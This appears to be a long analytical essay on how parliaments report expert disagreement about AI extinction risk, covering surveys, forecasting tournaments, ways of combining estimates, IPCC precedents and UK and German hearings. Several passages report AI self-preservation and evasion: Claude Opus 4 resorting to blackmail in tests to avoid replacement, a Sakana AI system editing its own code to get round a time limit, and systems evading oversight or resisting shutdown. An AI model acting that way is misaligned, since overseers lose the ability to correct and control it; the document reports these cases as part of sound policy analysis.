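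How an editor finds the experts matters even more than how many there are. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, recently published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers call the sample unrepresentative. They found people through their own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the self-selected audience gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent beforehand. An editor could assemble almost any balance of opinion from a list like the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects mostly second-hand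 estimates by well-known figures. They run from under 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

A questionnaire can also lose a view that an essay would preserve. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Häggström's university, put the likelihood at 60 to 80 per cent. Others said the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group, which a median would leave out, said that too little is known to give an estimate.

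Defenders of signed essays can find some support in CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. The paper, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance and much less from chance. It gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. A person can reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident to be of rolling a star, and four in six when asked how likely a star could possibly be. A survey that records only one number per person can't show which question each respondent had in mind, but an essayist can explain it in a sentence.

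The defenders are right that no single figure describes the division, because it depends on who counts as an expert and what the question was. But equal space can still misstate it. STOA could have printed the median, spread and response rate of the 2017 survey on one page of its collection, with a note on who had answered. Members would still have had to decide how much weight to give those guesses, but they would have known that Bentley was speaking for himself and not for his profession.

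### Experts against forecasters

Counting AI researchers' opinions assumes that they are the right people to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested that assumption in the summer of 2022. It held a tournament for specialists in the main threats to humanity and for "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of predicting world events over short periods. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

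Neither group is clearly the better judge. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, which is weak evidence of their skill over a century. The specialists know more about AI, but some probably chose the field because they were already worried. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gave a single figure for the tournament, a chance near 3 per cent, and left out the superforecasters.

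The same article covers a newer panel, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They counted either more than a million deaths or losses of over 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe. Because a financial loss alone can qualify, this 10 per cent is not comparable with the 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, which refers to the end of humanity.

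The Forecasting Research Institute has made this kind of mistake itself. It runs a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and forecasters, and it reported 23 per cent as the average expert's probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later say that this had happened. After outside readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

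The two groups disagree more on some questions than on others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports similar timelines for both groups in the panel's survey for April and May 2026. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If the people on this panel resemble those in the tournament, they disagree mostly about what happens after such a system exists, so a briefing that reports only disagreement over "if and when" leaves out most of their disagreement.

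### A joint statement of what divides the two sides

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, calls the method an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents design the inquiry together. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups started very far apart, and at the end the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

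The two groups spent April and May 2023 reading each other's material, arguing, and looking for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the strongest was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A legislator could use this crux now by asking whether anyone is running the test and whether the government will see the result. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to this crux but does not settle whether a system could resist an attempt to shut it down.

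Neither group moved substantially towards the other, despite weeks of contact with the strongest opposing arguments. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't come from a lack of information or of exposure to other views, because the project had supplied plenty of both. That is a fair inference for these 22 people, who had already argued about AI in public or in a tournament, but it may not hold for a member of parliament hearing the arguments for the first time.

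The participants found that they agreed more than their headline figures implied. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent, according to the institute's full report. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about speed and whether people will have time to correct their mistakes. Two essays written separately would be unlikely to reveal this, since each author has good reason to stress the differences.

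A statement like this partly addresses the charge of false balance. Readers learn from it why the sides differ, which is useful whether the sceptics make up half of the field or a twentieth. But it does not show how large each side is. The institute deliberately recruited equal camps of 11, so a reader who took this as the split in expert opinion would make the same mistake as one who inferred an even split from the four essays. A parliament that printed a joint statement would still need to print a survey of expert opinion beside it.

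The method also took participants weeks of work, and it required moderators and a shared willingness to put numbers on their beliefs. Bentley and Häggström might not have managed that, but they could have shared a page on which each said what would count against his view. Bentley's claim that each new kind of problem needs its own structure could be tested by seeing whether one system can learn many unrelated tasks without being redesigned. Häggström could have named a result that would reassure him, such as a proven way to give a system goals that stay fixed as it grows more capable.

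The 22 participants expected that learning the answer to one of their strongest questions, or cruxes, would close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly twenty. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the version published in *Risk Analysis* (Rosenberg 2025), accordingly has a subtitle about the limits of such collaborations. Legislators who postpone a decision until the evidence brings the experts together will probably still be waiting in 2030.

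## Do agreed and neutral texts lose the small chance of a very bad outcome?

If the experts still disagree in 2030, legislators will have to act on widely differing estimates. STOA printed the opposing views without combining them, but a commission or parliamentary researcher usually has to turn them into one statement. Critics of joint drafting and cautious wording argue that the small chance of a very bad outcome gets lost in the process. It can be lost even before drafting, when the estimates are combined into one number.

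### Ten experts and three answers

Suppose a parliament asks ten experts for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Eight answer 0.1 per cent, one answers 5 per cent and one answers 20 per cent. Real estimates of this risk vary at least as widely.

The median, the middle answer when all ten are in order, is 0.1 per cent, and it would be the same if the two worried experts had both said 90. The average is (8 × 0.1 + 5 + 20) ÷ 10, or 2.58 per cent. A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, uses the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25, and 0.1 per cent means odds of about 0.001. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives about 0.0026, a probability of 0.26 per cent. This method treats the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent as about as large as the step from 1 to 10.

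A parliament deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Assume the catastrophe would cost 10 trillion euros, not counting deaths.

| Way of combining the ten answers | Combined probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | €10 billion |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.26% | €26 billion |
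| Average | 2.58% | €258 billion |

A programme that costs 50 billion euros and removes the danger completely is a bargain judged by the average of the experts' estimates, but a waste of money judged by the median or geometric mean of the same estimates.

The average suits a parliament that can't tell which expert is right. If each of the ten has the same chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is exactly the average. But the average can depend heavily on one person's answer. The expert who said 20 per cent contributes 2 of the 2.58 percentage points, and the other nine average only 0.64 per cent. The geometric mean is less sensitive to a single high answer, but it would fall to zero if one of the eight shared Bentley's certainty and answered zero, whereas the average would barely change.

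People who work on such estimates have not settled on one rule for combining them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argued that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 per cent, but he preferred to show the whole distribution, in which a risk below 3 per cent is more probable than not. One participant in the online discussion of the essay thought the geometric mean of the odds was a sound default, but granted that there was a reasonable argument for the average too. Knowing that the risk is probably small helps someone who can wait to find out, but a parliament that has to act first must also allow for the worse possibilities, so the median is a poor guide for it.

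Each format would probably report the ten answers differently. An editor of opposing essays would pick an expert from each end of the range, so members would read "one in a thousand" in one essay and "one in five" in the other. A member who averaged the two would get 10 per cent, about four times the average of all ten, so this format can exaggerate the chance of a catastrophe. A commission would probably write that experts consider a catastrophe very unlikely. The two worried experts could print their figures in a dissent if they sat on the commission. A neutral briefing might report that most experts consider a catastrophe highly unlikely but some disagree. That is true, but a reader couldn't tell whether those who disagree put the chance at one in a hundred or one in two.

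Any of the three formats could instead print that eight experts put the chance at 1 in 1,000, one expert at 1 in 20, and another at 1 in 5. This takes one line and needs no method for combining the estimates.

### The ice sheets in the 2007 climate report

Climate science offers the best evidence on whether joint drafting loses the small chance of a very bad outcome in practice, because the IPCC has written agreed reports for governments since 1990 and people can compare them with later events. The best-known dispute is over a table in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, published in February 2007. The table gave a projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that the heading limited these figures to a range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

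Such changes happen when glaciers slide faster into the sea. In early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then sped up. The models of the time could not reproduce this. In them, Antarctica gained ice from heavier snowfall and so lowered sea level, as the IPCC (2007) explained in the chapter behind the summary. In the text of the summary, the IPCC added that faster ice flow could raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres if it grew in step with temperature. It said that larger values were possible, but that it understood too little to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

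Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, attributed this to the search for consensus. They argued that it had directed attention to expected outcomes, and that the printed numbers had then stuck in policymakers' minds. Governments now needed to hear about "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay". The long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* give the example of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The IPCC's 2001 summary included a figure for what the ice sheet might add after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention it.

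This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Recent observations had shown that the models were inadequate for West Antarctica, and Oppenheimer and his co-authors presumed that scientists no longer agreed on a figure. A text that prints only agreed figures must then leave it out. The printed range for sea level rise was narrower than in 2001, with a lower upper end, even though scientists had become less certain about the ice. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later used interviews to study how the agreement on West Antarctica had collapsed between the two reports, according to an abstract reproduced in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. The same could easily happen with loss of control, because a committee whose members put its probability anywhere from zero to 20 per cent will find it easier to agree on figures about jobs.

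The critics had a precedent in the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists used models of reactions between gases to project its loss. Some worried about other reactions, but most discounted these, and nearly all the models left them out. In 1985 a report revealed the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the neglected reactions turned out to be the cause.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group behind the 2007 summary, replied with several colleagues in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of "several misleading statements" and pointed to the passages where the summary qualified its figures. In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) insisted that a number in a prominent table was different from a qualification in the text. People often quoted the 59 centimetres without any qualification. Three of the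 four critics had themselves worked on the IPCC's report.

Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had cut its projection of sea-level rise from 88 centimetres in 2001 to 59. RealClimate called this incorrect, and a footnote in the summary shows why. The 2001 figures ran to 2100 instead of the 2090s, and would have had similar ranges if the IPCC had treated the uncertainties in the same way. Solomon was right that a careful reader could find the caveats, but Oppenheimer was right that readers would miss them, and his point matters more in a text for busy politicians. A chart in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* handles the problem better. A dark bar marks the range from the models, and a paler bar extends it to allow for the poorly understood ice.

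Oppenheimer and his co-authors suggested that smaller groups or "even competing teams of experts" could quickly write short reports on particular dangers. STOA did something similar in 2018. But Oppenheimer and his co-authors were writing about climate science, which had already established that people were warming the planet. AI experts have no comparable agreement about superintelligence, so competing reports would start with less common ground.

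### Do scientists prefer calm conclusions?

Oppenheimer later suggested more broadly, with Brysse, Oreskes and others in *Climate change prediction* (2013), that scientists are biased towards caution because they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and those who predict disaster risk being ridiculed as alarmists. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. The projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Temperatures, however, broadly matched the forecasts.

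*Science is the Shortcut* (2013), a blog post criticizing the paper, counted 11 cases in it. Scientists' estimates had been accurate in five, too low in five and too high in one. The post objected that the 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, and that anyone could choose a few, such as its mistake about Himalayan glaciers, to support the opposite conclusion. Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair, had noted that the errors people found in that report all seemed to overstate the danger.

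The critic's own count is less damaging than he thought, since five of the six misses were too low. If high and low misses were equally likely, at least five of six would still be too low about one time in nine. The count is therefore weak evidence of a bias, especially since the cases overlap and are not a random sample. Brysse and colleagues admitted that they had looked at only a small share of all climate projections.

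Even if they are right, the finding doesn't favour signed essays as clearly as it may seem, because a scientist who fears ridicule will be just as careful under her own name, perhaps more so. Joint drafting adds the need for other people's consent, and the ice-sheet case is much better evidence of the effect this can have. *The Limits of Consensus* is also often cited alongside a different complaint, that consensus hides legitimate dissent. The chapter *Scientific Consensus-Seeking* distinguishes this from the charge that consensus makes conclusions too conservative. The Bundestag's minority opinions answer the complaint about hidden dissent, but they answer the charge of conservatism only when a member holds the extreme view.

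### What "highly unlikely" means to a reader

Officials who avoid numbers have to describe probabilities in words. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the IPCC's phrases, in an experiment published in 2009 and then in the 24-country study that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed. In the 2009 experiment, people's interpretations depended partly on what they already believed about climate change, but adding the numerical range helped regardless of those beliefs. This may be the more useful finding for a parliament, because its members usually come to a subject with opinions.

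People tend to read low-probability phrases as meaning a higher probability than the writer intended, so cautious words don't necessarily make a danger look smaller. But they do hide differences between estimates. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers everything up to 10 per cent. That would include the estimates of nine of the ten imaginary experts, including two that differ by a factor of fifty.

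The UK government's 2023 paper on AI has this problem. The officials wrote in the summary that an existential threat can't be ruled out, which is as vague as the IPCC's remark that larger values were possible, because it would be true whether the chance was one in a billion or one in three. They also wrote that many experts thought the threat "highly unlikely", a phrase that readers can interpret differently. British intelligence analysts use a published yardstick on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent, so a minister used to their reports could think the paper meant a chance of at least one in ten. The officials probably meant a much smaller chance, because in the body of the paper they wrote that many experts saw a "very low likelihood and few plausible routes".

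They also gave the sceptics more room. In the body, the next sentence reports other experts' concerns that nobody can independently test hypothetical future systems and that discussing them may distract from more certain risks. The text mentions only that the people who worry have called for governments to make the risk a global priority. It doesn't say how likely they think a catastrophe is, although AI Impacts had been asking researchers this question since 2016.

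The paper's scenarios give a different impression. In one of the five for 2030, a company sells a system that it calls AGI. Testers can't tell whether it is concealing what it can do, and some researchers fear an uncontrolled superintelligence. The officials deliberately included no largely benign scenario, because most of the experts they consulted thought that governments would have to intervene to deal with the risks. A member would probably be reassured by the summary but alarmed by the scenarios. Neither gives a probability, and the officials explained that they distrusted quantitative forecasts because these often overestimate or underestimate technological progress.

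### Are the numbers too unreliable to print?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists gave 12 per cent or more, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published chart.

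A good track record doesn't help much either in judging forecasts of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives less than 1 per cent. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasts to err on the high side, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and because one of the rules gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens.

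They conclude that policymakers should ignore averages from surveys of researchers and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a guess, and that multiplying a guess by billions of lives can justify almost anything. This argument counts against the table above and the page of survey results that STOA could have added to its essays.

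Aryeh Englander replied in the comments on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make matters worse. Englander added that governments should also want policies that help if the risk turns out to be high. Another reader raised a difficulty for both sides. Astronomers can work out the danger from an asteroid first and the response afterwards, because its path does not depend on what people do, but the risk from AI depends entirely on what people build and how carefully. An estimate is hard to use unless the expert has explained which policies it assumes.

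The objection is a strong reason not to treat 2.58 per cent as a measurement, and a finance ministry that put the 258 billion euros in its budget would be making a serious mistake. It is a much weaker reason not to print the ten answers. Leaving out numbers doesn't remove guesses from the debate, because "negligible" is also a judgement about size, and each reader will supply a different figure for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves needed the tournament's figures to show how little the experts know, and they accept that published forecasts can serve policymakers if the forecasters explain their method and evidence. Their remaining argument is that people who want restrictions must first justify their estimates. A legislator may well accept this as a principle about the use of state power, but it won't help her judge how large the risk is.

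### The International AI Safety Report

The closest thing to an IPCC for AI is the series of reports set up by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. For the latest report, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, says the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It is therefore a neutral text, though its chair, Bengio, has a public position in the dispute.

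AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control if they learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, according to the report summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A legislator can ask a testing body about each of these abilities separately.

The authors also cautioned that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. That is accurate, and better than "highly unlikely" because it doesn't suggest that the field leans one way. Without figures, however, a reader can't tell whether estimates range from one in a million to one in a hundred, or up to one in two.

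The first edition, published in January 2025, had been more specific. It divided experts into those who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. People in the last group reason as Metzinger and Häggström did in 2018, and a member who knows about them can see why someone might support precautions against an event she doesn't expect. The House of Lords Library briefing, which drew heavily on this edition a year later, leaves this group out.

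## What do legislators read, remember and use?

The Lords Library left that middle group of experts out of its briefing, but a peer could finish the briefing in a quarter of an hour. At two minutes a page, the Bundestag's report would take her almost 27 hours. Supporters of neutral briefings conclude that a complete account does not inform a member who never opens it. Supporters of signed essays or commission reports reply that a member can read all of a short text, learn only that experts disagree, and mistakenly believe she has understood the subject. Both are claims about readers, some of whom researchers have studied.

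### How people in the UK Parliament use research

Kenny, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament*, surveyed or interviewed 157 people: 36 MPs, 16 peers, 35 people who worked for MPs, and 70 parliamentary staff. They also observed two select committees and followed two bills. Fewer than 25 MPs answered each survey question, so the figures for MPs are rough, and the researchers couldn't survey peers. Three of the five researchers had worked for POST.

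None of the 11 MPs who answered the question agreed that they had enough time to find and use research. Of 18 MPs, 11 got their research mainly from unsolicited material, whereas 39 of 47 parliamentary staff mostly looked for it themselves. MPs' reliance on unsolicited material favours campaign groups, which send their material straight to members' offices.

Long reports can still reach MPs through their staff, who drew on a wider range of research than MPs did. A good aide can condense one chapter of an 800-page report into a page for her member. But she can only pass on what the report contains, and the Bundestag's commission wrote three sentences on human-level AI.

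Respondents ranked the credibility of the source as their top reason for reading a piece of research. MPs ranked it third and the credibility of the methods only tenth. One MP said that the whole House accepts a Commons Library note as "beyond dispute", and another said that members assume anything from the Library is true. The Library has earned that trust, but members who trust it this much are unlikely to ask what a note leaves out. With signed essays, a member who judges a text by its author may side with the computer scientist without having followed his argument.

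Of 12 MPs, 11 listed statistics among the types of research they used most, and only three listed expert opinion. Among parliamentary staff, 46 of 49 listed expert opinion. A page of survey figures might therefore have reached more members in 2018 than the essays did. But one peer told the researchers that members who are unfamiliar with numbers "accept them and they don't question them".

In the interviews, 10 people described using research to support a view they already held, and 11 described using it to form one. Nine people, all of them staff, valued research for its balance. These counts are small and include only what people happened to mention, but they suggest that staff care more about balance than the members they write for do. A member who wants support for her view will quickly find it in a collection of opposing essays, and she can skip the essays that disagree with her.

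### Do members read POST notes?

In 2009 POST surveyed 52 randomly selected parliamentarians. Ninety per cent said they used its work to inform debate, and 70 per cent read POST notes for general interest. In the 2017 study, only five of 23 MPs named POST among the sources they used most regularly, while 18 named the Commons Library. Both results can be right, because a member who once used a fact from a POST note in a speech could say yes to the first survey without naming POST as a regular source in the second. Some respondents in 2009 may also have overstated their use out of politeness, because POST itself was asking.

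EPTA, a network of European parliamentary technology offices, says about 220 MPs, roughly a third of the Commons, had asked to receive every POST note. It also says POST's impact is difficult to assess, partly because parliamentarians are hard to survey. In *Windsor MP Welcomes Landmark Study Examining Use of Research by Parliamentarians*, a press release on his own website, Adam Afriyie, the MP who chaired POST, took the 2017 findings as validating notes that are "brief and accessible". The findings show that members want short texts, but not that they read POST's notes.

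Briefing notes may matter most where few outsiders can see them used. Bennett, in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, singles out committee scrutiny. Committee staff told Kenny and colleagues that research has the most influence at the start of an inquiry, when it shapes the questions that staff draft for members to ask.

Nothing on this scale seems to exist for the other two parliaments. In their review of earlier work on legislatures, Kenny and colleagues mention the European Parliament once, for cross-party groups that help connect research with policy, and the Bundestag not at all. A survey of readers would also miss one benefit of the German format, which is that the 19 members of parliament on the AI commission spent two years learning about the subject, whether or not anyone read their report. However, they made up less than 3 per cent of the Bundestag and spent very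 little of that time on superintelligence.

### Experiments on briefs and on politicians

In *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon and colleagues (2012) tested whether naming the author of an opinion piece changes its effect on readers. They sent people interested in international development a brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition. One version contained only the findings, a second added an opinion piece by a named expert, and a third printed the same opinion without his name. A control group received a brief on an unrelated subject.

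The brief hardly changed the minds of people who already held firm views, but it led many people without an opinion to form one that matched the evidence. The named expert's opinion did little to change what readers believed, though it seemed to make them more likely to pass the message on.

Most legislators who opened a text on superintelligence in 2018 probably had no firm view, like the readers the brief influenced. The first text such readers see matters a great deal, and a foreword that calls the danger science fiction could do lasting damage. The result on named opinions suggests that signed essays are shared more than unsigned notes, whether or not they are right. Pinker's public recommendation of Bentley's essay fits that pattern. But the readers in the trial were not politicians, and the brief reported the results of existing studies, while no such studies exist for AI catastrophe.

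In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 Danish local politicians figures on how satisfied users were with two providers of a public service. When the researchers labelled one provider public and the other private, many politicians misread figures that contradicted their views on privatisation. The researchers expected more evidence to correct this, but it made the politicians rely more on their existing attitudes.

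If that held for AI risk, a longer and more complete account would give members more material to argue with. It may not hold yet, because privatisation divides Danish parties, while AI catastrophe has not become a party question in any of the three parliaments. But the Danish figures had a correct answer, so a politician's misreading could be identified. Nobody can check a member's reading of the evidence on superintelligence that way, so there will be more scope for bias once parties take sides. A parliament that wants its members to read a full account with an open mind should publish it before then.

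### Where the three texts turned up later

The 2018 essays have had no obvious influence on the European Parliament's debates or resolutions. Trade unionists outside parliament have used the Bundestag commission's report. POST's work has mostly reached other briefing staff, in the Lords Library and the Scottish Parliament.

Missing citations are weak evidence that nobody read a text. Members who speak for three minutes rarely name their sources, and a resolution can repeat an essay's argument without citing it. If committee staff use a POST note to write questions, a later reader will see only the questions. A citation doesn't prove that a member learned much from the text either, as Giménez Barbat's passing reference to Häggström's essay shows.

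It is easier to see what lawmakers used instead. In July 2025 members of the AfD, a far-right party in the Bundestag, put at least 30 written questions to the German government about AI systems that act on their own. The questions and answers appear in the Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). The AfD members relied on an Austrian news site for their account of tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and reported that the model had acted to protect itself in 84 per cent of the scenarios. They did not mention that Anthropic had designed the test so that the model could only blackmail someone or accept its replacement. Because of that design, the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

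Their second case, which came from a technology blog, was an experimental system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that had changed its own code to get round a time limit. They also cited the German Ethics Council, but their introduction did not mention the 2020 commission. The commission had written nothing about systems that resist being shut down, so they would have found little to quote.

The government replied that it had no further information about the Claude tests. It named the *International AI Safety Report* as one of its sources on the risks of general-purpose models, so a neutral text had reached it. When asked whether it was considering a moratorium on AI that might modify itself, it described the EU's AI Act and said it planned no additional national rules for AI models.

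### A debate in Westminster Hall and a speech in Brussels

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a 90-minute debate on AI safety. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), he thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of superintelligence, for helping him prepare, and encouraged all MPs to read the briefing the group had sent them. He cited a neutral text, a Commons Library briefing, for the share of the country's electricity that data centres use. On the danger of extinction, he quoted Bengio, Stuart Russell and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as a 2023 statement by researchers and industry leaders. He quoted no expert who disagreed with them.

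He quoted Hinton as putting the risk at more than 50 per cent. Hinton has explained that this is his own impression, and that he lowers it to 10 to 20 per cent to account for other people's opinions. An MP who repeated only the higher number would have left out the disagreement Hinton had allowed for.

Twelve backbenchers spoke after Mohamed, for about three minutes each. Most of them raised present harms such as chatbots that give dangerous advice, fake images and the use of novels as training data. Only Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, made superintelligence his main subject, and called for a global prohibition until people can understand and control it. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not mention superintelligence in his reply. No speaker cited POST, which had apparently published no note on loss of control. The debate is some evidence for the defenders of short briefings, because members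 had little time and relied on a short text that someone had sent them. On this risk, the text came from a campaign group.

MEPs have heard each side of the dispute on separate occasions. In November 2017, a month after the workshop that led to the four essays, EU research commissioner Carlos Moedas told the STOA panel that press coverage of AI was "alarmist and panicked" (Science Business, 2017). In February 2026 Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, told MEPs in Brussels that the world was on a path towards loss of control.

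PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the campaign group's own account of the meeting, reports that Russell said most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies built a superintelligence. He also said that eight out of ten top AI researchers were convinced that artificial general intelligence would lead to a loss of control. In the AI Impacts survey available at the time, at most about half of the researchers had put the chance that high. The survey did not ask them to assume that someone had built a superintelligence. That assumption would probably have raised their estimates, so Russell could be right about extinction. But the account names no survey to support either "most experts" or "eight out of ten".

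PauseAI quoted four of the European Parliament's 720 members, all of them concerned, under a heading about parliamentarians agreeing on the risks. Others at the meeting may have objected, but a campaign group had little reason to report objections. Members could at least find Häggström's case and Bentley's together in the 2018 collection.

### Can a hearing supply the missing replies?

Bentley never answered Häggström in print, and readers could not ask him to. Committee members can ask a witness to respond to an opposing argument on the spot. A week after the Westminster Hall debate, a committee of MPs and peers questioned two American professors together: Roman Yampolskiy, who has given some of the highest published estimates of the danger, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania.

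In the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, told the witnesses that he had been sent an unsolicited book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and had so far read only the introduction. He asked how concerned they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick said four or five. He was more sceptical about anyone building such a system, but said he did not need to be right, because many people who study the field are very worried and the stakes are so high. He told members not to let his five discourage them from listening to "the 11s".

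Within a few minutes the committee had learned how far apart the two men were, and that even the less worried one thought the risk deserved attention. But the scale was crude, because it measured concern rather than probability. Yampolskiy later remarked that their average was about eight, which describes neither man's opinion. A committee that wanted an agreed position could easily adopt such an average seriously.

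Lord Murray of Blidworth asked the witnesses how certain they were of their forecasts. Yampolskiy relied on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and thought there was probably a 90 per cent chance of AI matching people at any online job between 2027 and 2030. Mollick gave an example of failed forecasting. In 2022 the best forecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders 8 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025.

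The example is a weak reason to distrust superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since it concerns the speed of progress rather than the danger. No one in the room suggested a date nearly as late as the one the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a few months later.

The pairing was also less balanced than it looked. Mollick said several times that superintelligence was not his subject and declined to estimate its likelihood, so the committee heard an extreme version of the case for worry and only mild doubts in reply. Neither witness argued, as Pinker does, that people capable of building a superintelligent machine would also give it sensible goals. The balance of a hearing, like that of opposing essays, depends on who chooses the participants.

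Kenny and colleagues described how Westminster committees choose evidence and witnesses. The chair, the staff and a specialist adviser have the most influence over a select committee's evidence. When a committee examines a bill, the party managers choose the witnesses and have an incentive to call people who support their side. A hearing on a future AI bill could therefore have the same weakness as the Bundestag's commission. Members may also hesitate to press a witness. One MP said his chair had told him off for asking his own questions instead of those in the brief.

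Persistent questioning can bring out partial agreement between experts. At a hearing in September 2023, transcribed in the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked two computer scientists in turn whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, posed a limited or an existential risk. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor who was also chief scientist of a company that sells such models, saw no strong existential risk from them. Russell said that he "would not completely disagree" about the models as they then existed. He saw them as one piece of the puzzle and thought the largest missing piece was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans in the real world.

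Stowell asked Russell to explain. Russell said that a program that plays the board game Go can look 60 or 70 moves ahead, but a robot sends its motors a command every millisecond, so looking 70 steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. People can plan further ahead because they first decide to attend a meeting and work out the footsteps later. If researchers found out how to give AI that ability, he said, it would become much more useful and much more dangerous.

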